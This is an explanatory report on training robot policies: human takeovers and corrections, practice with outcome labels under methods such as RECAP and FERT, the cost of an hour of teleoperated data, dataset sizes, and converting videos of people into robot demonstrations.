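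After a takeover, the robot follows the leader arms again, and the motors let the operator feel some of the force on the robot. The torque on a leader joint is

$$\tau = \alpha K_p\,\Delta\theta + \beta K_d\,\Delta\omega$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the angle of the robot's joint minus that of the leader's joint, and $\Delta\omega$ is the same difference between their speeds. $K_p$ and $K_d$ set how strongly the motor reacts to a difference, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ scale the force down so that the operator doesn't have to fight the robot's full weight.

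Wu and colleagues compared corrected episodes with the same number of complete demonstrations on two industrial tasks:

| Task | Episodes in total | Demonstrations only | With corrections, retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 36 | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| Moving parts | 20 | 58.3% | 91.7% |

The operators steered for much less time in the corrected episodes because the policy controlled the robot the rest of the time. They still had to watch, so their paid time fell by less. The percentages all equal fractions with denominators of 12 or 18, so there were probably few trials.

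Simulated tests, in which a trained policy stood in for the operator, gave mixed results. Using corrections instead of complete demonstrations by the same stand-in raised success from 51% to 57% with 40 episodes on the Square task, and from 70% to 97% with 20 episodes on a two-armed transport task.

### What a takeover reveals

Suppose the policy starts to carry the coffee towards the laptop and the operator takes over. Unlike an ordinary demonstration, the recording then contains evidence that the operator thought the robot's course was bad enough to interrupt.

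The recording of a takeover doesn't show what the robot was doing wrong. The operator may have been worried about the laptop, the tilt of the cup or an elbow about to hit a lamp. The mistake may also have begun long before the operator took over. An operator has to take over early to show how to avoid a mistake. If all the takeovers are late, the corrections show how to recover but do little to discourage the robot from approaching the laptop.

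The learning algorithm may also ignore the robot's actions that the operator disapproved of. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used human-gated DAgger on many robots at once and trained only on the commands that operators gave during takeovers. Training neither copied nor penalised the policy's own actions just before a takeover. They also dropped the start of each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or jerk the controls.

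It is even harder to interpret an operator who does nothing. They may approve, may not have noticed the problem, or may think it too small to justify an interruption. In $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a Physical Intelligence paper named after the model it introduces, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) write that taking over disrupts the run, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. An operator is unlikely to interrupt a robot just for folding a shirt a little slowly.

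### RECAP: adding practice and outcome labels

Physical Intelligence's method for fixing such problems, published in November 2025, is called RECAP. It combines demonstrations and takeovers with practice, in which the robot attempts the task alone and a person labels each episode as a success or a failure. The starting point is a vision-language-action model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which the team trains further on demonstrations of one task. It then goes through three steps, once or several times:

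1. Robots attempt the task, people label the outcomes, and operators take over in some of the episodes.
2. The team trains a value function, which estimates how well an episode will turn out from what the robot currently observes and the instruction.
3. The team retrains the policy with a marker that tells it whether each recorded action was good or not.

The outcome label determines the reward at each step $t$ of an episode that ends at step $T$:

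$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at } t=T \text{ after a success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at } t=T \text{ after a failure}\\ -1 & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

In a successful episode, the total remaining reward is therefore minus the number of steps left. In a failed episode, it is much lower because $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large. The team scales these totals to between −1 and 0.

The value function divides that range into 201 bins and gives each bin a probability. Training raises the probability of the bin that contains the actual result. The estimate is then the average

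$$V(o_t) = \sum_b p(b \mid o_t)\,v(b)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation, $v(b)$ is the value that bin $b$ stands for, and the instruction is left out to keep the formula short. Bins allow the network to represent a situation that will end either very well or very badly, such as a robot holding a shirt by one slipping corner.

The advantage of an action measures whether things went better or worse than expected after it:

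$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

During training on a particular task, $N$ is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the value function expects the robot to need another 1,000 steps, and a second later it expects 900. Before scaling, the advantage is

−50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50

so the robot made two seconds' worth of progress in one. If it drops the shirt and the estimate rises to 1,600 steps, the advantage is −50 − 1,600 + 1,000 = −650.

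If an action's advantage exceeds a threshold, the policy's input includes the text "Advantage: positive"; otherwise, it includes "Advantage: negative". The team usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counts as positive. The policy learns from all the data and always receives the positive marker when it runs. A good grasp in a failed episode can still be marked positive, so the method doesn't penalise every step before a spill.

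RECAP marks every operator correction as positive, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also say in the same paper that experts can't guarantee consistent quality. A clumsy correction therefore counts as good, and a slow one may teach the robot to be slow. RECAP marks the action that caused the takeover as negative only if its estimated advantage is too low.

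### The formula for the improved policy

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the mixture of operators and earlier policies that produced the data, and let $I$ be the positive marker. The improved policy chooses actions with probability

$$\hat\pi(a\mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid I,o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The fraction measures how much more common an action is among the good examples than in the data as a whole, and $\beta$ sets how much weight this ratio gets. The network can estimate both probabilities because the team leaves the marker out of a random 30% of the training examples.

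Suppose the robot can lift a sleeve with its left or right arm, and the data contain both equally often. With the positive marker, the probabilities are 0.8 for the left arm and 0.2 for the right. If $\beta = 2$, then

- left: 0.5 × (0.8 / 0.5)² = 1.28
- right: 0.5 × (0.2 / 0.5)² = 0.08

Dividing each by their sum, 1.36, gives probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06. With $\beta = 1$, which Amin and colleagues use by default, the probabilities would stay at 0.8 and 0.2. Values of $\beta$ from 1.5 to 2.5 were sometimes useful, but high values could make the robot move too aggressively.

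The formula keeps an action's probability at zero if it is zero in the data. This kind of practice can make a rare good action common, but only if operators or chance variation in the policy first produce it.

### Laundry, boxes and 13 hours of espresso

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a robot with two arms. Their main measure, throughput, is the number of successful completions per hour, so it rewards both speed and reliability. The table compares the final policy with the same model before practice, when it had learned the task only from demonstrations:

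| Task | Time limit | Practice episodes | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 autonomous in each of two rounds | Throughput up by 50% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 s | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
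| Assembling boxes | 600 s | 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |

Success rates reached about 90% or higher on every task except varied laundry. Box assembly got slower at first, and its throughput rose only after the second round. The final policies also beat the company's earlier pretrained models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and $\pi_{0.6}$.

Two other learning methods, advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), did much worse than RECAP on T-shirts and shorts. All three used the same practice data, so this comparison is the paper's best evidence that the marker itself helps.

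In longer runs, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. It also assembled boxes that a factory used for real packaging. The paper doesn't report how many drinks the robot made or how many attempts failed in the 13-hour run, so the run is evidence of endurance but not of how often the robot fails. Physical Intelligence ran all these tests on its own model.

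People still had to label outcomes, reset the scene and take over when necessary. In the espresso task, slightly more than half of the practice episodes contained corrections.

The speed gains matter because, as Guo and colleagues found, a policy copies its operator's pace. On T-shirts and shorts, the policy trained on good demonstrations usually succeeded but was slow, so the team raised the threshold until only about a tenth of the data counted as positive. Each step reduces the reward by one point, so the training favoured speed even though no demonstration had specified it.

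This can in principle make a policy faster than its operators, but Amin and colleagues don't report the operators' throughput, so the paper doesn't show whether it did. They say the policy's speed on T-shirts and shorts became very similar to the operator's, which made it hard to give corrections.

### Practice on 96 robots

The October 2026 study by Yu and colleagues does compare policies with operators, although on success rather than speed. The researchers come from Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI, so here too a developer tested its own system. They first trained policies on demonstrations, then on takeovers. After that, the robots practised without any corrections, using a method called FERT:

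1. An operator labels each autonomous episode as a success or a failure and resets the scene.
2. From each failed episode, the algorithm takes up to three seconds of observations from just before the end.
3. It searches the successful episodes for the ten most similar moments, judging by camera images and joint positions.
4. Training then draws more often on the actions around those moments.

Failures thus determine what the robots practise, but the policy copies only successful actions. FERT needs neither a value function nor a good-or-not marker.

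Each policy made 120 attempts per task on two robots that had not supplied training data. Six operators made 20 attempts each by teleoperation. The success rates were:

| Task | Operators | Demonstrations only | After takeovers | RECAP | FERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 90.8% | 35.8% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 82.5% | 65.0% | 85.8% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 71.7% | 15.8% | 60.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
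| Assembling a stool | 83.3% | 63.3% | 81.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone | 75.0% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% |
| Average | 80.7% | 36.3% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 97.3% |

After the takeovers, the policies were on average about as reliable as the operators, and practice made them more reliable still. Their advantage was clearer over the average operator than over the best one. At least one operator succeeded in all 20 attempts at the flower, T-shirt and stool tasks. Two succeeded in 19 of 20 at packing phones, but another managed only 5 of 20, which lowered the average considerably. Part of the gain from practice may come from matching the consistency of a good operator.

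The comparison with RECAP does not fairly rank the two algorithms, because Yu and colleagues ran only one round of RECAP, replaced its value function with a smaller one for each task, and started from a policy that had never been trained with markers. For phone packing, they collected 458 new episodes for RECAP, on top of 978 from the takeover stage, while the 96-robot FERT run collected 9,834.

That amount of practice mattered. With 4 or 8 robots, FERT lowered the phone-packing policy's score from 79.2% to 50.8% and 70.8% respectively, and it raised the score only with 16 robots or more. The search for similar moments was also essential. With 16 robots, FERT reached 86.7%, but copying successful episodes without the search gave 64.2%, which is below the starting point. Practice can evidently make a policy worse when it learns from too few of its own successes or from the wrong ones.

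Human attention is the main resource needed to work at this scale. The 96-robot run lasted just under seven hours, excluding the lunch break, and the fleet finished about 24 episodes a minute, each of which needed a label and a reset. Yu and colleagues don't say how many people did this, but if each episode took one person a minute, the run would have needed about 24 people working continuously. Others had to be available to repair robots, 22 of which developed faults during the day. Nobody had to teleoperate, which takes more skill than pressing a button and tidying a table.

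### A humanoid in a supermarket

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues, July 2026) adapted RECAP for a much smaller project. The team used a single graphics processor, Nvidia's GR00T model and a Unitree humanoid that restocks crisps on a supermarket shelf. Their value function has 101 bins and takes only images and the instruction as input. It marks 40% of the data as positive, and the team, like Amin and colleagues, marks every correction as positive.

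A person still watched the robot and took over when its behaviour became erratic. When an operator fumbled and recovered during the original demonstrations, the team cut the fumble and kept the recovery, which provides some of the same information as a takeover without a separate practice session.

Practice made the policy more robust at first, but after repeated rounds its performance began to fall as the robot's own runs came to dominate the training data. Sala Sisó and colleagues restarted each round from the original pretrained model to limit this drift, as Amin and colleagues had done, but restarting evidently did not prevent it entirely.

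### The success criterion as a second specification

When training also uses outcome labels, the demonstrations are only part of the specification. Someone has to define success, and that definition can include requirements that the demonstrations failed to convey.

Amin and colleagues tested this with a T-shirt that had to be folded with its collar centred and facing up. They laid it out in a way that often caused the policy trained on demonstrations to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of practice under this strict criterion, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. According to the paper's main text, the policy learned without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for this test. Either way, the team removed a specific unwanted behaviour, although only for one shirt in one starting position.

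A criterion can also contain prohibitions. In Yu and colleagues' scoring rules, a stool attempt fails if the robot pokes the table, and a flower attempt fails if the vase moves more than 2 centimetres. Even a careful operator would find it hard to convey the 2-centimetre limit by demonstration alone.

A label covers only what the person assigning it checks. Suppose the criterion for the coffee task is that the cup reaches the back of the table quickly and without a spill. If the policy once carries the cup over the laptop and nothing goes wrong, the episode counts as a success. Because this route is also quicker than going around, RECAP would tend to mark those actions as good. With practice, the policy could therefore lose the habit of avoiding the laptop that it learned from the operators. It would first have to try the shortcut, which is unlikely if no demonstration came close to it but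 becomes more likely with more practice.

The penalty for failure is another choice that the demonstrations don't determine. Suppose a careful movement takes 100 steps and always works, while a hasty one takes 60 steps and sometimes fails at the end. By total reward, the hasty movement is better whenever its failure rate is below

$$\frac{100-60}{C_{\text{fail}}}$$

Sala Sisó and colleagues used $C_{\text{fail}} = 80$, which puts the limit on the failure rate at 50%. With a penalty of 1,000, the limit would be 4%. The right penalty depends on what a failure involves, such as picking up a bag of crisps or replacing a laptop.

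### Are demonstrations only a starting point?

The results support this view for skills that people can score. After practice, robots folded faster and packed phones more reliably than they had after copying alone. Rajeswaran and colleagues' hammering hand and the Minecraft agents that made diamond pickaxes had already improved this way in simulation.

Practice requires a policy that already succeeds fairly often, however. After training on demonstrations alone, the phone-packing policy succeeded in 2 of 120 attempts. FERT copies only successful episodes, so it would have had almost nothing to train on. The takeovers raised success to 79.2% before practice began. Across all five tasks, takeovers added 44.7 percentage points and practice added 16.3, though practice started from a higher level, where further gains are harder.

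The demonstrations also remain the only source of information about anything the labels don't cover, such as avoiding the laptop or handling a customer's clothes gently. A team that discarded them after the first stage of training would have to write every such preference into the success criterion, which is close to the problem demonstration was meant to solve. Keeping the original demonstrations in the training data, as RECAP does, helps preserve these habits, but the demonstrations make up a smaller share of the data with every round.

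### What changed during practice

A deployment trial usually changes several things at once. Between their before and after measurements, Amin and colleagues added hundreds of episodes recorded on the robot, outcome labels and, on most tasks, corrections to the policy's training data. The trials had no comparison policy trained on new demonstrations that took the same number of operator hours, so they can't show how much of the improvement more demonstrations alone would have produced. Wu and colleagues matched the number of episodes, but they studied corrections without outcome labels.

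It is also unclear how far the results carry over to other operators and places. When Yu and colleagues trained on takeovers from a single robot, success at stool assembly fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. They suspect that the policy overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Their final tests used different robots, but of the same model.

Neither Amin and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report unwanted behaviour separately from failure. A policy that became faster by passing closer to people or gripping objects harder would look like an improvement as long as its episodes met the success criterion. To detect this, a team would have to count near misses and measure grip forces before and after practice.

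## What an hour of teleoperated data costs

Practice can improve a policy only after operators have recorded enough demonstrations for the robot to succeed fairly often. Potter (2026) writes in *How to Train Your Robot* that expense is probably the biggest drawback of teleoperation, because every recording needs a real robot and a person to steer it. Published figures for an hour of data range from about $117 to $1,000, but they are hard to compare because one is a quote, one is a company's top price, and another is an estimate that leaves out the cost of the robot.

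### How many paid hours make one usable hour

A usable hour is an hour of recorded demonstration that passes quality checks. It takes several hours of paid work to produce one, partly because someone has to put the objects back before each new attempt. The labour cost is

$$\text{labour cost per usable hour} = \frac{w}{h}$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage and $h$ is the number of usable hours that one person-hour of work produces.

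Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, give the figures needed to work this out. Their paper is about turning videos of people into robot training data, and they recorded teleoperated demonstrations for comparison. Each session occupied two people, and each person-hour yielded 38 episodes, or about 14 minutes of demonstration. At $20 an hour, the wage of the Minecraft contractors, labour alone comes to

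20 ÷ (14/60) ≈ $86 per usable hour

The 14 minutes come from the paper, but the wage is an assumption. At $40 an hour, the same work would cost $171.

The missing 46 minutes have two causes. An average episode lasted about 22 seconds, and the two people together recorded 76 an hour, or one every 47 seconds. The robot was therefore idle for about 25 seconds between recordings, and having two people on the job halves the yield per person again. As a formula,

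$$h = \frac{L}{n\,t}\,(1-d)$$

where $L$ is the length of a recording, $t$ is the time from the start of one episode to the start of the next, $n$ is the number of people, and $d$ is the share of recordings that someone later throws away. Lee and colleagues' numbers give 22 ÷ (2 × 47) ≈ 0.23 with nothing thrown away.

Longer tasks yield more data per reset. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes ABC-130K, a public dataset whose episodes average 95 seconds. If two people still needed only 25 seconds between episodes of that length, labour would cost about $51 per usable hour instead of $86. That is probably optimistic, because a long task such as packing a bag also takes longer to reset.

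An hour of Minecraft play costs little more than the player's wage, because a new world loads by itself and one person can do everything.

### Failed episodes, checking and labels

Operators also fail, even at tasks they know well. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, noticed that around 15% of the human demonstrations in their DeepMind dataset had not accomplished the task by the end of the episode. A team that discarded 15% of its recordings would pay $101 per usable hour instead of $86. The six operators Yu and colleagues tested failed more often, in 19% of attempts on average and 28% when charging a phone. Discarding 28% of recordings would raise the cost to about $120 per usable hour.

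The true share of wasted recordings may be larger. Potter's impression is that only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful for training. This is not a measurement, but a successful episode can add little to a dataset that already contains many like it. If half the recordings were useless, the $86 would become $171.

Cabi and colleagues avoided some of this waste by keeping all their data, including failures and data from old tasks. People then drew a curve over some of the videos to show how close the robot was to finishing the task, and a learned reward function scored the rest. One annotator could label hundreds of frames a minute, so a 20-second episode of 200 steps took a minute or less. Many teams delete their failures, which removes the kind of negative demonstrations that helped in the cleaning and walking experiments.

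Somebody has to watch the recordings to decide what to keep, and more detailed labels take more work. ABC-130K includes descriptions of the subtasks within an episode for only 1,552 of its 3,553 hours.

### Taking the $290 estimate apart

In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) include most of these items in an estimate for North America. They had no verifiable price quote there, so they had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 calculate the estimate from a web survey and their own records. The only measured part is the time their own collections took. For five two-armed tasks, an episode took 36 to 65 seconds of operator time, including resets and pauses, and produced 11 to 28 seconds of data. This is close to Lee and colleagues' 47 seconds for 22 seconds of data.

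The rest are assumptions:

- an operator earns $40 an hour (job postings ranged from about $22 to $55)
- the team discards 25% of episodes
- supervision and quality review add 45% to the operator's cost
- processing each usable episode afterwards costs $0.30

The last three come from a vendor's published breakdown. The next table applies them to the two ends of the measured range, on the assumption that the shortest recordings also took the least operator time:

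| Running cost per usable hour | 28 s of data in 65 s of work | 11 s of data in 36 s of work |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's time | $93 | $131 |
| After discarding 25% of episodes | $124 | $175 |
| With supervision and review | $180 | $253 |
| With processing | $218 | $351 |

In the paper's own results, an hour of data costs $217 for the cheapest task and $358 for the most expensive, with an average of $286 that the researchers round to $290. The low and high assumptions give a range of $190 to $520. Short episodes make an hour of data more expensive because resetting takes up a larger part of each cycle and there are more episodes to process.

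The operator's time accounts for less than half of either total, so a team that negotiated a lower wage for operators would save less than it might expect, unless it also cut supervisors' pay.

Both papers propose alternatives to teleoperation, so a high cost figure supports their case. But they include enough detail for a reader to substitute other numbers. At a $40 wage and with a quarter of the footage discarded, Lee and colleagues' rate gives $229, which is within the range for Zhang, Ma and colleagues' tasks even though it includes no separate supervision or processing.

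### Robots and premises

None of these labour figures includes the robot. How much it adds depends mainly on how many hours it works. Allshire and colleagues mention a dataset, AgiBot-World, that Chinese developers recorded on a $30,000 robot. Suppose such a robot lasts for 4,000 hours of sessions and records for 28 minutes of each hour, as in Lee and colleagues' set-up. Its price then adds

30,000 ÷ 4,000 ÷ (28/60) ≈ $16 per usable hour

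If a laboratory used the same robot for only one 200-hour project, the robot would add $321 to the cost of each hour. Repairs would be extra in both cases.

This arithmetic is why large collection centres try to keep their robots busy. In a China Daily interview republished by the Fujian government (2026), the head of Joyful Embodied described plans for a training ground of more than 3,000 square metres where each robot would work 24 hours a day. Operators would have to work in shifts, but the company would need fewer robots to collect the same amount of data.

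Data collection sites can be elaborate because a policy needs training data from the kind of place where it will work. A centre that opened in Beijing in 2025 covers 10,000 square metres and has 16 full-scale replicas of settings such as homes, factories and care facilities, according to the Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). The San Francisco company Encord has built replicas of a furnished home and a data-centre server rack at its site in Hayward, California.

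### Estimates, quotes and prices side by side

Encord charges robotics companies up to $1,000 an hour for movement data, according to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper gives no breakdown of this price, which is a maximum, so a typical client may pay less. It mentions the figure while discussing data from robot arms, but Encord also records people sorting objects by hand, so the price may not be for robot-arm data alone.

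Zhang, Ma and colleagues obtained a quote in China of about 800 yuan ($117) for an hour of custom data, which they take to mean a usable hour. This full-service price should include the robot and the premises, which makes the gap with North America larger than a direct comparison of the prices shows.

| Amount per hour | Kind of figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $86 | Reported collection rate at an assumed $20 wage | Two people's time, including resets |
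| $290 (range $190 to $520) | Estimate for North America, made with a language model | Operator, discarded episodes, supervision, review and processing, but no robot, premises, set-up or operator training |
| About $117 | Quote from China | Full service |
| Up to $1,000 | Seller's highest price in the US | Finished data, with no breakdown |

The formula can also be used to check whether a price is plausible. At 14 minutes of data per person-hour, a price of $117 leaves about $27 per person-hour, which has to cover all the provider's costs. This is possible where wages are low. A price of $1,000 leaves $233 per person-hour, far more than any operator in these sources earns. The difference could pay for robots, replica rooms, engineering for an unusual request, unsold time and profit, but the published information doesn't show in what proportions.

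A buyer who needs only a few hours may still find $1,000 reasonable. Someone starting from nothing would have to buy a robot, build the control rig, train an operator and write the recording software before recording any usable data.

### Eight hours of pouring coffee

Fernando Flores, a "senior robotic pilot" at Encord, can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. The Los Angeles Times reports that he wears hand and arm sensors to control a pair of mechanical arms remotely, making them pick up the pot, fill a mug and put the pot back. He then checks for spills, pours the coffee back into the pot by hand, and repeats the process hundreds of times. At Lee and colleagues' rate, two people working together would complete about 600 short episodes in an eight-hour day.

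Flores told the newspaper that the repetition "can cause some discomfort" but becomes second nature after a while. He still often spills, and deletes the attempt when he does. He also has to invent variations, such as moving the mug or changing the objects around the coffee maker. A colleague scatters batteries, pens and scissors over a desk, walks back to the controls and uses the robot to tidy them up. Another operator plugs cables into penny-sized sockets all day.

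China does this work on a larger scale. It has more than 40 state-owned collection centres, according to the same article. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026), which relays an investigation by the news site Rest of World, reports that one Shanghai startup employs hundreds of young people who spend their days in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons. SiliconANGLE calls the picture "rather bleak". Sixth Tone's *Inside China’s Robot Training Factory* describes a 4,000-square-metre site in Shanghai where young operators guide robots through thousands of everyday tasks. A reporter for Understanding AI watched men in China use headsets to make humanoids open fridges, sweep up rubbish and move pillows.

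Tiredness may also affect the data, since a policy copies its operator's pace and could learn to move more slowly from recordings made at the end of a long shift. Lee and colleagues' 14 minutes come from a research project, and the yield over months of full-time work could be lower once breaks, sick days and staff turnover are counted. None of the published figures measures this.

Teleoperation also allows the operator and the robot to be in different countries. Tutor Intelligence, a company in Massachusetts, has a facility with 100 robots. Ten of its remote operators work in Boston, and the others are abroad, in Mexico and the Philippines. The scene still needs resetting, which somebody has to do where the robot is, unless the robot can do it itself. Suppose one of the two people in Lee and colleagues' sessions does all the steering from abroad for $5 an hour, while the other stays with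 the robot for $20. Labour then costs

(5 + 20) ÷ (28/60) ≈ $54 per usable hour

instead of $86. The $5 is invented, but the example shows why moving only the operator abroad saves less than the wage gap suggests. The saving also assumes that the cheaper operator is about as skilled, since an inexperienced one can need so many more recordings that the lower wage doesn't pay off.

### The size of the datasets

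ABC-130K was the largest open teleoperation dataset when it came out in June 2026. Its creators worked at several universities, Amazon and the robotics company XDOF. The table uses the count from the dataset's paper, which is 134,806 episodes of 195 tasks. XDOF's page for the dataset, *ABC-130k*, lists slightly fewer episodes and slightly more hours.

| Dataset | Robot | Teleoperated hours | Episodes |
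|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | Two low-cost arms | 3,553 | 134,806 |
| AgiBot-World | Two-armed | 3,000 | |
| MolmoAct2 | The same model of arm as ABC-130K | 720 | |
| ActionNet | Humanoid with dexterous hands | About 140 | Over 30,000 |
| DeepMind's RGB dataset | One arm | 31.9 | 6,200 |

ActionNet, released by the robot maker Fourier, shows how much scarcer humanoid data are. Its episodes average only about 17 seconds, so its episode count makes it look closer in size to ABC-130K than it is. DeepMind's dataset has 193 hours, but trained policies and scripted random movements produced most of them. DROID, an older, well-known single-arm dataset, consists largely of picking up one object and putting it somewhere else, according to Allshire and colleagues.

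Private collections are bigger. Allshire and colleagues developed their methods on an internal dataset of 7,000 hours before the public dataset was ready, and Physical Intelligence pretrained the model it used for RECAP on tens of thousands of hours.

Nobody has published what ABC-130K cost, but the rates above give a rough idea. At 14 minutes of data per person-hour, its 3,553 hours would take about 15,000 person-hours, or more than seven years for one person working full time. At $20 an hour, that labour would cost about $305,000, though ABC-130K's longer episodes should reduce it considerably. At the North American estimate of $290 per hour of data, the total would be about $1 million, and at Encord's highest price it would be $3.6 million. Many university laboratories could not afford even the lower sums, while the highest is small for a large technology company.

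Hours of data from different datasets aren't interchangeable. The Open X-Embodiment collection covers many robots and tasks, but Allshire and colleagues find it hard to use because its quality varies widely and its records of instructions and actions are unreliable. An hour of data that was cheap to collect can become expensive if an engineer has to spend a day working out which action values close the gripper.

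### Why a new task brings a new bill

Zhang, Ma and colleagues write that the cost of teleoperation recurs with every new task, scene or viewpoint. It recurs because the recordings serve as the specification.

Lee and colleagues found that skills learned from teleoperated demonstrations carried over poorly to other tasks. They fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's pretrained model $\pi_{0.5}$ on 200 teleoperated episodes of four tasks in which a robot picks up an object and puts it in a container. On those tasks, the model succeeded in 47.3% of trials with one robot and 69.6% with another. On seven tasks without teleoperated demonstrations, it averaged 3.1% and 1.0%. It sometimes managed to pick up an unfamiliar coffee pot, which is close to what it had learned, but never managed to pour, brush or use both hands.

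A new scene can cause nearly as much trouble as a new task. Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained the same model on 100 teleoperated episodes for each of five tasks. The policies succeeded in 84 of 100 trials in the original scene, but in only 46 with an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light. An operator could record more episodes with different cloths and lamps, but each arrangement would add to the cost, and the next customer's scene might still differ from all of them.

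Changing the robot makes the stored actions unsuitable. Lee and colleagues used two robots, one with 6 degrees of freedom in each hand and the other with 20. A command for the first doesn't specify how to move most of the second's finger joints. The researchers therefore recorded 50 demonstrations of each task on each robot, which doubled the collection work.

Their method needs no teleoperated demonstrations of a new task, but it still requires a few hours of teleoperated video for each new robot. They used 3.79 hours for the first robot and 2.53 hours for the second. At their collection rate and a $20 hourly wage, that is about $325 and $217 in labour. Each robot incurs this cost only once, so the cost per task falls as the robot learns more tasks.

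### What pretraining changes

Pretraining doesn't remove the bill for a new task, but it can make the bill much smaller. Lee and colleagues measured success with different amounts of teleoperated data on their four tasks, always starting from $\pi_{0.5}$:

| Demonstrations per task | Person-hours for all four tasks | Labour at $20 an hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | $21 | 18.8% |
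| 30 | 3.16 | $63 | 34.8% |
| 50 | 5.26 | $105 | 47.3% |

An operator and a helper could record the largest of these sets in an afternoon. But the robot still failed more than half the time, too often for use in a kitchen, and success was still rising at 50 demonstrations, so these figures don't show how many demonstrations a reliable policy would need. They also don't show how much pretraining reduced that number, because Lee and colleagues didn't train a policy from scratch for comparison. The Toyota team provides better evidence of a reduction, having found that broadly trained policies could match single-task ones with a fraction of the demonstrations.

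Zhang, Ma and colleagues' 100 episodes per task, which gave the 84% success rate, would cost between about $107 and $170 in labour by their own estimate. Whether that is cheap depends on how many other tasks share the pretraining data. If the data for pretraining cost $P$ and developers use them for $K$ tasks, then the cost of data per task is

$$\frac{P}{K} + N c$$

where $N$ is the number of new demonstrations and $c$ is the cost of each. With the $1 million estimated for ABC-130K and only ten tasks, the first term is $100,000, and recording each task separately would almost certainly be cheaper. With 10,000 tasks it is $100, about the same as the new demonstrations. For a laboratory that downloads ABC-130K, the first term is zero, since its creators released it under a free licence.

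*MM-ABC* (2026) takes this approach with a policy for robots that move around while using two arms. Its developers pretrained the policy on 5,166 hours of cleaned data from 12 datasets and 17 types of robot, then teleoperated just over 30 new hours for more than 40 tasks. The new recordings made up less than 1% of the total and averaged about 45 minutes per task.

In a related approach from 2019, Cabi and colleagues still had an operator record demonstrations for each new task, but they drew three-quarters of each training batch from the whole store of earlier recordings. A learned reward function scored those old recordings for the new task, so an attempt at stacking blocks could help teach the robot to lift one. The approach works best when the tasks share a robot and similar objects, as they did in DeepMind's robot cage.

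Pretraining saves least on difficult skills. Allshire and colleagues note that a pretrained policy may be enough for simple tasks, but more complex ones need further rounds of correction by an operator. They also released more than 100 hours of evaluation runs on real robots. Such runs need a robot, a person to reset the scene and someone to judge the result, and none of the prices per hour of data includes these costs.

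## Comparisons of teleoperation with cheaper sources of demonstrations

Researchers have tried to avoid the cost of teleoperation by filming people, using simulation to generate many demonstrations from one or a few, and having a software agent write a program that does the task. Each method has to get robot actions from a source other than an operator's controls.

### Filming people

Instead of teleoperating a robot, a person can do the task with a hand-held gripper like those in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The path the gripper records becomes the path for the robot's hand. But Strong, Dhawan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real2Sem2Real* that these grippers are custom hardware and that each task requires hundreds of demonstrations with them.

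Robots with fingers are harder to teach this way because no exact conversion exists from a person's hand to a robot's. Lee and colleagues add that even a perfect conversion would copy the shape of the grip but not how firmly the hand holds the object.

They film a person from the position of the robot's head camera and turn the film into a video of the robot doing the task:

1. An image model replaces the person's arms and hands with the robot's in a few selected frames.
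2. A video model fills in the frames between them, following the movement of the person's hand.
3. An inverse dynamics model, like the one that inferred key presses from Minecraft videos, works out the robot's joint commands from the new video.
4. Software corrects the wrist position using a 3D reconstruction of the person's hand.

Lee and colleagues checked the actions by replaying them in simulated copies of 66 filmed scenes. The simulated robot completed the task in 69.7% of the scenes, compared with 34.8% when the actions were converted directly from the person's hand. With the directly converted actions, most failures happened because the robot reached the object but didn't grip it securely.

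They then trained policies for two real robots. Both data sources covered four pick-and-place tasks, while seven other tasks had only human videos:

| Training data | First robot, 4 tasks | First robot, 7 tasks | Second robot, 4 tasks | Second robot, 7 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation only | 47.3% | 3.1% | 69.6% | 1.0% |
| Converted videos only | 57.1% | 48.5% | 60.7% | 40.3% |
| Both | 75.9% | 73.0% | 79.5% | 46.9% |

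The columns for the seven tasks show that films can teach a task nobody has teleoperated, but not that films are better than teleoperation, because the teleoperation policy had no demonstrations of those tasks.

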